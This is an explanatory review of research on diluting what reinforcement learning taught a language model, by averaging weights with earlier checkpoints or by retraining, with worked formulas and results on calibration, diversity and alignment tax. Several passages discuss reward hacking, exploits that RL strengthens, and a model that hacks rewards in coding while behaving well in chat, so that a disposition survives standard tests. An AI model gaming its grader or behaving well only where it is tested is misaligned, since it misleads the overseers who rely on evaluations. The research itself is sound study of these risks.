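# Diluting what reinforcement learning taught a language model: averaging with earlier weights, and retraining

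## The two methods and three tests of whether they work

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train the model in stages and can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point.

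In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, and each adjustment raises the probability of the word that actually came next. This yields a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue this next-word training on a much smaller set of texts that show the behaviour they want, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the adjustment makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader can be a program that checks a sum or runs code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers.

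RL can leave a model overconfident, less varied in its answers and more inclined to pursue outcomes. Developers can try to counteract these effects in two fairly simple ways, by averaging the RL-trained weights with those of an earlier checkpoint or by training the model further with SFT. Either method may not remove a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. It might only change how the model behaves in the situations people test. It might also remove the skills the developers used RL to teach.

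### Why reward might produce goals

Text prediction and reward favour different behaviour even in a toy problem. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on nine million written-out puzzle games. In each game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and beside it lie two tools, such as a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five. In a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer opens it, but a failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. If 5% of locks have changed, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice.

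The games came from a scripted player who switched to the hammer with exactly those probabilities, and the base models learned to do nearly the same, putting 22% on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. This is close to optimal for text prediction, since the prediction error is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. But if one attempt is left after two failures and only leaving the room earns reward, the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key about 35%. A model that splits its choices 57 to 43 then wins about 47% of the time, while one that always takes the hammer wins 57%, so the reward, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues put it, "does not pay for calibrated beliefs". After RL, the models put 77% on the hammer after two failures and only 10% after one, when the key is still the better choice.

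The new behaviour also spread across obstacles. In a variant where the training text showed the switch more rarely, 138 of 210 RL runs did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 learned to switch on some. In one run, the model's probability of switching on a particular obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the alternative tool there during RL. Apparently RL had strengthened a general rule, roughly "when the usual tool fails, try the other one". RL rewards getting around any obstacle that keeps the model from scoring, whereas text prediction favours this only to the extent that the writers of the text did it. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but these models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words, so it is poor evidence of how strong the mechanism would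 be in a large assistant.

If the grader has a flaw, the same mechanism strengthens behaviour that exploits it. Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a weakness in the task or grader instead of doing the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it similarly, as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained by RL in deliberately flawed environments often find such exploits without being told to.

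Researchers disagree about how general these habits become. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats RL as a selection process in which any computation that leads to rewarded actions gains influence. On this view, a broad motivation has an advantage over a set of narrow habits, because the set does badly on each new training task that no existing habit covers. The essay also says the narrow habits may be enough if training has only a few kinds of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a goal of getting reward is simpler because it needs no further reasoning about why reward is useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that training for long-term cumulative reward easily instils the wrong goals, and proposes building general AI systems that have no goals of their own.

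Not all the evidence supports this. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned context-dependent hacks through RL and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but otherwise generalised very little. The disagreement matters for the remedies because if RL instils one broad goal, weakening it should change behaviour everywhere at once, whereas if RL instils a bundle of habits, a remedy can remove the one that an evaluation happens to measure and leave the others alone.

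### Averaging and retraining

Averaging combines two checkpoints of the same architecture, weight by weight:

averaged weights = (1 − λ) · earlier weights + λ · later weights

The interpolation weight λ is the share of the later, more heavily trained model. At λ = 0 the result is the earlier checkpoint, and at λ = 1 it is the later one. If a parameter was 0.20 before RL and 0.30 after it, λ = 0.25 gives 0.225. Combining models this way is called merging, and "dilution" is a fitting word when the purpose is to weaken what later training added. Merging requires both checkpoints but no further training.

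Supervised retraining needs only the later checkpoint and a set of texts to train it on, such as ordinary web text, answers from the earlier model, or examples of a task done honestly. Each training step raises the probability the model assigns to those texts. The procedure doesn't steer the weights back to their values before RL, so the model can learn to reproduce the examples with different weights and keep much of what RL changed.

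It is a little surprising that averaging works at all. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out that a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and that averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives something no better than a randomly initialised network. The exception is networks that share part of their training. Frankle and Dziugaite (2019) studied this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by measuring error along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks and recording the largest rise, which researchers call a barrier. When there is practically no barrier, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers often say they lie in the same basin, a region of weights where error stays low.

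In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between image models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. They did find clear barriers between models trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models also ended up closer together in weight space. On a set of clip-art images, they were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for the two trained from scratch.

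Language models show the same contrast. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Every mixture of the two produced passable text, and the text became smoothly more positive as the positive model's share increased. They then mixed a smaller GPT-2 with a model they had pretrained separately with the same architecture, and the mixtures failed at basic language.

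Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee that averaging will work, though. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that on language tasks such as recognising paraphrases, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can end up in a few separate basins, each corresponding to a different way of generalising. Shared ancestry isn't strictly necessary either, since *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) joins independently trained models of up to a billion parameters after rearranging their weights into a common coordinate system. This exception hardly matters for undoing RL, because the earlier checkpoint is the later one's direct ancestor.

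RL may be an especially favourable case because it moves the weights so little. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in a row, once with RL and once with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that score well. The RL model ended 1.84 units from the starting weights, and the evolution strategies model ended 173 units away. RL left about 88% of individual weights practically unchanged. No barrier of low accuracy separated the two end points. On the path from the starting model to the RL checkpoint, accuracy on the trained task rose quickly, and it fell soon after the weights moved past the checkpoint. These results cover only accuracy, and a disposition that nobody measured could change in almost any way along the same path.

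Rofin and colleagues suggest why a mixture behaves so gently. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, a straight-line approximation describes the effect of the move well:

behaviour at λ ≈ earlier behaviour + λ · (later behaviour − earlier behaviour)

If the approximation held exactly, a model averaged at λ = 0.5 would lose half of the unwanted disposition and half of the skill it gained. Averaging can preserve the skill while weakening the disposition only where the approximation fails, as it sometimes does. For example, Wortsman and colleagues averaged fine-tuned image classifiers with their pretrained versions. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task rose by 1.6 points instead of falling. However, this averaging restored robustness to new images, which is quite different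 from removing a goal.

### Measuring confidence and variety

Much of the evidence on dilution concerns two side effects that are easier to measure than goals. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence can be a number that the model writes down or the probability that it gives to its answer. Take ten answers at 90% confidence of which six are right. Accuracy is 60%, and the gap is 0.30. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts all answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

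ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) · |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If the same model also gave ten answers at 60% confidence and got six right, that group would have no gap, and the ECE over all twenty answers would be 0.15. A model can have a low ECE without being accurate. One that guesses at random on four-option questions, gives each answer 25% confidence, and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero. ECE should therefore be reported with accuracy, as in Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025). Their paper, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-trained models were far more overconfident than their base models.

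Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when one asks it the same thing repeatedly. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem. They counted the distinct final answers and the distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and measured how similar the solutions were in meaning. A related figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

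pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both average 50% with one attempt per problem. With four attempts, the model whose answers vary averages 94%, while the other stays at 50%.

Dang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect RL to narrow a model. They analysed a simplified case with several equally good choices and one bad one. Under standard RL algorithms, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, one good choice gains an early lead by chance, its reward makes it more probable, and by the end of training the model makes only that choice. With the penalty, the good choices keep their starting proportions, so RL preserves variety but cannot add any. In their experiments, averaging a late SFT checkpoint equally with an early one recovered nearly all of the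 lost pass@k.

Calibration and variety don't measure a model's goals. A well-calibrated model with varied outputs can still cheat on its coding tasks, so recovery on these scores is at most indirect evidence that the rest of what RL taught is gone.

### Three tests of reversal

Anyone who kept the earlier checkpoint can reverse RL exactly by loading it, which is the same as averaging with λ = 0. This removes every trace of the disposition, but also every skill that RL added. People want to keep the capability and lose the disposition, so a fair assessment compares the remedied model with the RL-trained model on capability and with the earlier checkpoint on the disposition.

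How close a treated model is to the earlier checkpoint depends on the test used. The *standard test* compares their behaviour on the usual evaluation, such as a benchmark of questions or a set of chat prompts. The *transfer test* compares their behaviour in other settings. These should include agentic tasks, where the model takes many actions with tools to reach a result, and prompts that resemble the ones from training. The *trace test* checks whether a model that behaves well still retains traces of the old behaviour. It measures either the probability of the old behaviour, even when the model does not produce it, or the relearning speed, which is how quickly further training on the behaviour brings it back.

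A model can pass the standard test and fail the transfer test because a disposition may depend on context. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites a model from Anthropic that hacks rewards in coding and behaves well in chat. That model would pass a test made of chat prompts before any remedy was applied, so passing the standard test is evidence that a remedy worked only if the untreated model fails it. Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that RL agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training settings. They used more than 250 unfamiliar environments to study how agents from over 100 training sequences would generalise.

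Models can also reach equal scores in different ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) examines models that all fit the same data, some by relying on an incidental cue that correlates with the right label and others by ignoring it. The models can perform similarly on data that contain the cue, but they behave differently on counterfactual inputs, where the experimenter changes only the cue. A prompt that resembles training serves a similar purpose for a language model by restoring a cue that the usual evaluation lacks.

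The trace test instead detects behaviour too improbable to turn up in the model's responses. Suppose RL raised the probability that a model cheats on a certain task from 0.25% to 88%. That is a rise from about −6 to +2 in log-odds, the scale on which small changes in a network's outputs add up. If averaging acts linearly on this scale, a half-and-half mixture sits at −2, a 12% chance of cheating. An evaluation that records only the most probable response would find no cheating, although cheating is still nearly fifty times as likely as at the earlier checkpoint. At smaller probabilities, even sampling fails to find the behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the probability of each action directly because the actions they cared about could be as rare as one in 100,000 decisions.

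Such small remainders could matter as soon as training resumes. In the same puzzle experiments, the model learned a rare action through RL once it had succeeded with it enough times. When the training text showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, no run learned it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times the budget. The base model's probabilities before RL roughly predicted how much practice a run would need. This suggests that two treated models could differ widely in how fast a disposition returns under further RL, even if neither shows it in a hundred samples. However, the experiments tested only first learning, not relearning after a remedy.

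Fast relearning does not prove that a trace remains either, because some behaviours are easy to teach to any capable model. Relearning speed means little unless it is compared with how fast the earlier checkpoint learns from the same examples.

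## Averaging an RLHF model with its starting checkpoint

Researchers first averaged RLHF models with earlier checkpoints to recover lost skills, not to weaken goals. RLHF often makes a model worse at things it could already do, a loss called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and compared several ways to reduce it.

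Their starting checkpoint was the model after SFT on chatbot conversations. For RLHF they mainly used rejection sampling. In each round the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. Rejection sampling is supervised training on answers selected by reward, so they also checked the main findings with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

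As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too. Averaging the final weights with the starting checkpoint restored part of the lost performance but lowered the reward. Lin and colleagues plot this trade-off as curves and give no single figure for the reward lost.

The other remedies also reduced reward, and nearly all gave a worse trade-off than averaging. These included stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added parameters. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on the other two groups of tasks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a sample this small, from a pretraining set of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or word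 fragments), leaves some abilities underrepresented.

### Different proportions for different layers

Varying λ across layers worked better than using a single λ for the whole network. Lin and colleagues split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the other two at their RLHF values. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the task scores. This contradicts the straight-line approximation, which implies that a mixture loses skill and disposition equally.

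The proposed explanation comes from a simplified classifier that relies on n features of its input, each of which sometimes fails. If two such models do the same task using entirely different features, their average is as accurate as a model with 2n features, because many features rarely fail together. The average gains nothing if both models use the same features, or if their tasks have nothing in common. The early layers of a language model represent basic features such as words, which matter as much for translation as for chat, so averaging those layers could help both. The theory covers only a one-layer classifier, so it is at best a plausible explanation for a real language model.

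They then gave each block its own λ. They fixed the average of the three λs and searched for the combination that made the RLHF model's own high-reward answers most probable. This improved on uniform averaging for all three training methods. With six or nine blocks instead of three, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell.

They recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2, and say it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Their formula defines the ratio as the RLHF model's share, so this mixture would be four-fifths starting checkpoint. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that averaging lowers the reward, and the ratio may have been reversed somewhere. At this ratio, averaging raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9.

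This way of choosing the proportions, though, is counterproductive if the goal is to weaken a disposition, because it selects the mixture that best preserves high-reward behaviour. If flattery or an exploit earned the reward, it will tend to preserve that as well.

### WARP and the trade-off between reward and KL divergence

Later work measured dilution against a more general quantity than task scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a trained model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, here the starting checkpoint. For a given prompt,

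KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and the reference model give to each. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model found unlikely. Most RLHF subtracts a penalty of β times this divergence from the reward. A large β keeps the model close to its start but limits how much reward it can earn.

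Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, tried to get more reward for the same divergence by averaging weights at three points in training. Ramé had already worked on a simpler method called Rewarded Soups, which averages models trained on different rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, to set the balance between them afterwards. WARP, short for Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies, was tested on Google's Gemma 7B with one reward model. ("Policy" is the RL term for a model considered as a way of choosing actions or answers.)

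The first step changes what the penalty refers to. Instead of measuring divergence from the fixed starting checkpoint, WARP measures it from a moving average of the model being trained:

new anchor = 0.99 · old anchor + 0.01 · current weights

The anchor trails the model by roughly a hundred steps, so the penalty keeps the model near its starting point early in training and gradually allows it to move further away. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 on the reward model's scale for β = 0.1 and about −0.46 for β = 0.01. Removing the penalty made the reward climb quickly, but the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, which Ramé and colleagues attribute largely to reward hacking. The moving anchor allowed higher rewards than the fixed anchor did at either β, without such a large divergence.

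Next, WARP merges two or more models trained separately from the same start. In these experiments the runs differed only in the order of their prompts, yet they moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. The plain average of two perpendicular changes is 71% as long as either one, so it pulls the model back towards the start. WARP uses spherical interpolation instead, which combines the changes layer by layer and keeps their full length. For an equal mix of two perpendicular changes, it multiplies each by about 0.71, rather than the 0.5 used in a plain average. Spherical interpolation gave more reward than plain averaging, at a slightly higher divergence.

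In its third step, dilution, WARP averages the merged model with the checkpoint that the runs started from. Ramé and colleagues varied λ, the merged model's share of the average, between 0 and 1. As λ fell, the divergence shrank proportionally more than the reward. At the same divergence, the diluted models had higher reward than the checkpoints saved during the RL runs.

Finally, the mixture at λ = 0.3 becomes the starting point for another round of RL, merging and dilution. Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds, and the trade-off improved each time, but by smaller amounts. They also compared answers side by side with those of Mixtral, a larger open model, on a scale where a slightly better answer scores 0.5 and a much better one 1.5. A single RL run with the moving anchor averaged 0.07, while WARP averaged 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. The third-round model also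 scored 66.8% on a benchmark of school mathematics, against 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1, but the two models had different training recipes, so the gap can't be attributed to averaging alone.

Google later used an improved version of WARP as part of the RL stage of Gemma 3's training, according to the model's technical report (2025).

WARP uses dilution to do more RL. Each move back towards the starting weights gives the next round of training a better place to begin, and the final model can get more reward than ordinary training would have given it. A low KL divergence from the starting model also doesn't show that a disposition has gone, because developers average the divergence over many prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, a model almost always gives an answer to which the starting model gave a probability of 0.1%. The divergence on that prompt is about 6.9,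 but it adds only 0.007 to the average.

### What dilution does to an ideal policy

The KL penalty also makes it possible to work out what dilution should do in theory. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, did this for a model that RLHF has trained perfectly. Such a model maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the policy that does so is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

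where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*.

Now mix the log-probabilities of the two models, with share λ for the RLHF model:

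log π_λ(y) = (1 − λ) · log π_ref(y) + λ · log π*(y) + constant

Since log π* is just log π_ref plus r/β and a constant, this gives

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y) ÷ β)

This is the same formula as before, with β/λ in place of β, so the mixture is exactly the model that perfect training would have produced with the same reward and a stronger penalty. For a half-and-half mixture, the penalty is twice as strong.

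If two answers start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 2 and β = 1, RLHF raises the probability of the better-rewarded answer to 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. At λ = 0.5 the exponent halves and the probability is 0.73, so the model still prefers that answer, but less strongly. Its average reward is 0.46 above the starting level instead of 0.76, and the KL divergence drops from 0.33 to 0.11. The mixture therefore keeps about 60% of the reward gain with a third of the divergence, similar to the pattern Ramé and colleagues found when they lowered λ.

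In this idealisation, dilution weakens the reward's influence on the model without changing the direction of that influence. For any λ above zero, better-rewarded answers are more likely relative to worse-rewarded ones than they were at the starting checkpoint. If the reward model overrates flattery, the diluted model still favours flattery more than the starting checkpoint did.

The formula has a less obvious and more worrying consequence for behaviour that RL rewarded heavily. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of only 0.1% but earns 20 more reward than the honest answer, again with β = 1. (A gap of 2 has the same effect at β = 0.1, the default for both Liu and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues.) The table compares this exploit with the mild preference above.

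| λ | Mild preference (starts at 50%, reward gap 2) | Exploit (starts at 0.1%, reward gap 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 96% |
| 1 | 88% | over 99.9% |

A half-and-half mixture loses much of the mild preference but still uses the exploit 96% of the time. The exploit rate falls below 10% only when λ is below about 0.24, and by then most of the mild preference is gone too. Dilution weakens a useful skill as much as an exploit if both started out equally rare and earned the same extra reward.

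The same formula limits what RL can add. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes KL-regularised RL as reweighting behaviours already present in the pretrained distribution, and indeed an answer with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability under π*. Dilution therefore leads back to the starting checkpoint's own mix of good and bad behaviour. For example, Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. The starting checkpoint gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 the mixture did not endorse crime but still offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised strongly against the idea. In this case, dilution weakened a useful behaviour that the training had taught.

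Values of λ above 1 amplify the effect of RLHF instead of diluting it, and so show the effects of optimizing harder for the same reward. Liu and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to rewrite lists of arguments as natural prose without adding any claims. With λ close to zero, the model added claims, and at λ = 2 it added fewer. At λ = 5 it became incoherent and copied the arguments word for word, which avoids new claims but fails to turn the list into natural prose. These are single illustrative outputs, so they are consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

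### How far real models depart from the ideal

The derivation applies to probabilities of whole answers, but nobody can calculate Z over every answer a language model could give. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions one token at a time. This is an approximation, because it rescales the probabilities at every step without accounting for the answers each token could lead to.

Averaging still works fairly well. When a larger model judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts, the mixed models had similar win rates to models retrained from the starting checkpoint under the corresponding penalties. The mixed and retrained models were also close for small λ in how often they gave human-preferred summaries a higher probability than rejected ones, but the gap grew as λ rose.

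They also used mixing to find a better penalty for Zephyr-7B. On a chat benchmark the mixture at λ = 0.5 scored almost as well as the full model, so they retrained Zephyr with double the penalty:

| | Starting checkpoint | Original Zephyr | Retrained with double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.5 | 12.7 | 30.0 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 43.6 | 57.5 | 54.7 |

The weaker training recovered 73% of the lost mathematics score and kept 80% of the gain in truthfulness. This is better than an even trade, which would have recovered half the loss and kept half the gain. The chat score was 7.23 out of 10, against 7.37 for the original. These results come from a retrained model, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model with averaged weights would score.

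Averaging weights adds a second approximation, because it matches averaging the models' outputs only as far as the straight-line approximation holds. Ramé and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that it does, but note that other work has found limits to it. Liu and colleagues tested weight averaging on Zephyr and found that it worked, but less well than mixing outputs. However, mixing outputs requires running two models, which roughly doubles the time and memory needed for every answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to match the mixed predictions. The straight-line approximation can also fail badly in some reasoning models, which change abruptly at certain values of λ.

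The most serious gap is that real training doesn't reach the optimum. In theory, a smaller β always allows more reward. When Lin and colleagues trained with PPO, this held only down to β = 0.05. Below that, across more than 20 runs, the model collapsed before reaching its highest possible reward. In some runs, it suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences.

The success of averaging is also evidence of the same gap. If RL training reached the ideal policy π*, dilution could at best match training with a stronger penalty, because no policy earns more reward than π* at the same divergence. Yet WARP's diluted models beat the checkpoints from its RL runs, and Lin and colleagues found that averaging handled the alignment tax much better than raising the PPO penalty did. Training must therefore have changed the models in ways that the reward didn't require, and averaging apparently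 removed some of those changes. This is encouraging for recovering skills, but we can infer little from it about a disposition that the reward did favour. The derivation predicts that this part of the change will shrink but keep its direction.

The derivation also needs a penalty. Without one, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the best-rewarded answers, and mixing log-probabilities leaves every other answer at probability zero for any λ above zero. Real training without a penalty leaves those answers with some small probability, so dilution can still make them more likely, but how much depends on how long the training ran and what the model happened to try.

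## Mixing base and instruction-tuned models to recover calibration and diversity

Lin and colleagues averaged an RLHF model with the checkpoint from just before RLHF, which had already been through SFT. Hu and colleagues instead merged finished chat models with their base models, which dilutes the effects of all post-training, including SFT. They measured calibration as well as accuracy.

The experiments mixed the official base and instruction-tuned releases of three open model families: Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1. The instruction-tuned versions are the ones people chat with, and their share of the mixture, λ, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The experiments tested the mixtures on five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options. GPQA covers graduate-level science, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The fourth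 benchmark is the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words.

Hu and colleagues tried plain averaging, spherical interpolation and DARE-TIES, a method that randomly drops some of the weight changes and rescales the rest. The choice made little difference to accuracy or calibration. At λ = 0.4, all three gave Gemma-3-12B an MMLU-Pro accuracy of about 44% and an ECE of 0.22 or 0.23. Spherical interpolation made a difference in WARP, where it combined nearly perpendicular changes. But a model and its fine-tuned descendant have almost the same weights, so the arc between them is practically a straight line. The figures below are for spherical interpolation unless otherwise stated.

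### How post-training damages calibration

Post-training lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its ECE from 0.02 to 0.53. If the post-trained model is overconfident across the board, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93%. Across seven Gemma and Qwen models, ECE rose from at most 0.07 to at least 0.33, although accuracy rose or fell by no more than about three percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose less, from 0.06 to 0.19.

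These experiments can't show whether RL is responsible for this. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for any kind of alignment-related post-training, so the two models they average differ by much more than RL. Averaging weights during RL evidently doesn't prevent severe overconfidence, since Gemma 3 is severely overconfident even though its RL stage included a version of WARP.

To separate the stages, one needs a model whose developers released every intermediate checkpoint. Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, is one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to each of its checkpoints and counted the wrong answers that the model gave with at least 95% confidence. The base model made 63 such errors. The count rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RL with automatically checked answers. Confident correct answers became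 more common too, so the error rate among confident answers is more informative. It went from 4% in the base model to 8%, 12% and 13% in the later ones, whereas a well-calibrated model that is at least 95% confident should be wrong at most 5% of the time. RL made the problem worse, but it accounts for less than a third of the added errors. (Accuracy figures for some models differ between parts of the paper, so the order of the stages is more reliable than the exact rates.)

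Studies differ on how much SFT alone harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three checkpoints from one Mistral lineage and found the DPO model significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models did better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on identical data and found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while both RL and DPO made calibration worse. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT can degrade calibration considerably. These results are compatible, because SFT favours calibrated probabilities on its own training data but doesn't guarantee them on questions unlike those in the data.

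RL with checked answers doesn't fix overconfidence by itself either. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from models before RL and found none that committed to the final answer with moderate confidence, so RL had no such responses to reinforce.

The prompt format also matters. Huang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B the same questions in its chat format and in a bare question-and-answer format. It made 637 confident errors in the chat format and 108 in the bare one, compared with 18 for the base model. They conclude that the weights cause most of the increase and the format only a minor part, but their counts don't support this very well. Removing the chat format eliminated about 85% of the added errors in Llama-3-8B, about two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and half in Mistral-7B. Much of the overconfidence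 therefore depends on the chat format, and someone who tested these models only in the bare format would badly underestimate it.

### What merging recovers

The results for Gemma-3-12B show both the appeal of merging and its price:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
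| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.4 the mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, and its ECE is less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. But it loses much of the ability that post-training was meant to provide, with instruction following dropping from 77% to 41% and hard mathematics from 56% to 39%.

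A mixture at λ = 0.4 undoes 62% of the damage post-training did to calibration, 63% of the gain in instruction following and 43% of the gain in mathematics accuracy. The straight-line approximation predicts 60% for all three. Calibration and instruction following therefore change about as much as one would expect from having less post-training in the model, but mathematics accuracy falls surprisingly less than predicted.

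Hu and colleagues describe the mixtures as "Pareto-superior". One model is Pareto-superior to another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so the claim depends on which measures are included. They include two, accuracy and ECE on the same benchmark, and on these the λ = 0.4 mixture is superior to the instruction-tuned model. No mixture in their full results is superior once IFEval is included, because none follows instructions as well as its instruction-tuned parent. This holds for all seven models and every merging method in those results.

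Gemma-3-27B comes closest. At λ = 0.9, the merged model beats the instruction-tuned one on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard and equals it on hard mathematics. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro falls from 0.48 to 0.34, while its IFEval score drops by three points. That looks worthwhile for most purposes. But Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default, and at that setting the IFEval score falls from 81% to 52%. A model merged at λ = 0.5 might suit a system that only answers multiple-choice questions, but it would make a poor assistant.

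They also report that merging helps larger models more, with the two largest Gemma models gaining over four points in MMLU-Pro accuracy. Those gains are relative to the instruction-tuned parents, which score lower than the base models on this test. Relative to the base models, the gains are 1.9 and 2.5 points. The other families don't show a clear trend with size either. Compared with the instruction-tuned parent, the best mixture gained about five points for Qwen2.5-3B, under three for Qwen2.5-7B and almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B.

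Nobody has proven why a mixture can be more accurate than both of the models it combines. Hu and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation rather than a theory, that post-training pushes the weights into a narrow region where the model overfits, and that mixing moves them back towards a flatter region where models generalise better. The results would also fit the idea Lin and colleagues proposed for their early layers, that two models make fewer errors together when they rely on partly different features.

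Values of λ above 1, which amplify post-training, made nearly everything worse. At λ = 2, Gemma-3-12B scored 10% on IFEval and under 1% on hard mathematics, and its MMLU-Pro ECE rose to 0.67. Liu and colleagues got usable text at λ = 2 when they mixed two models' outputs instead of their weights, though they used a different model and task. The collapse may therefore come more from extrapolating the weights than from amplifying post-training itself.

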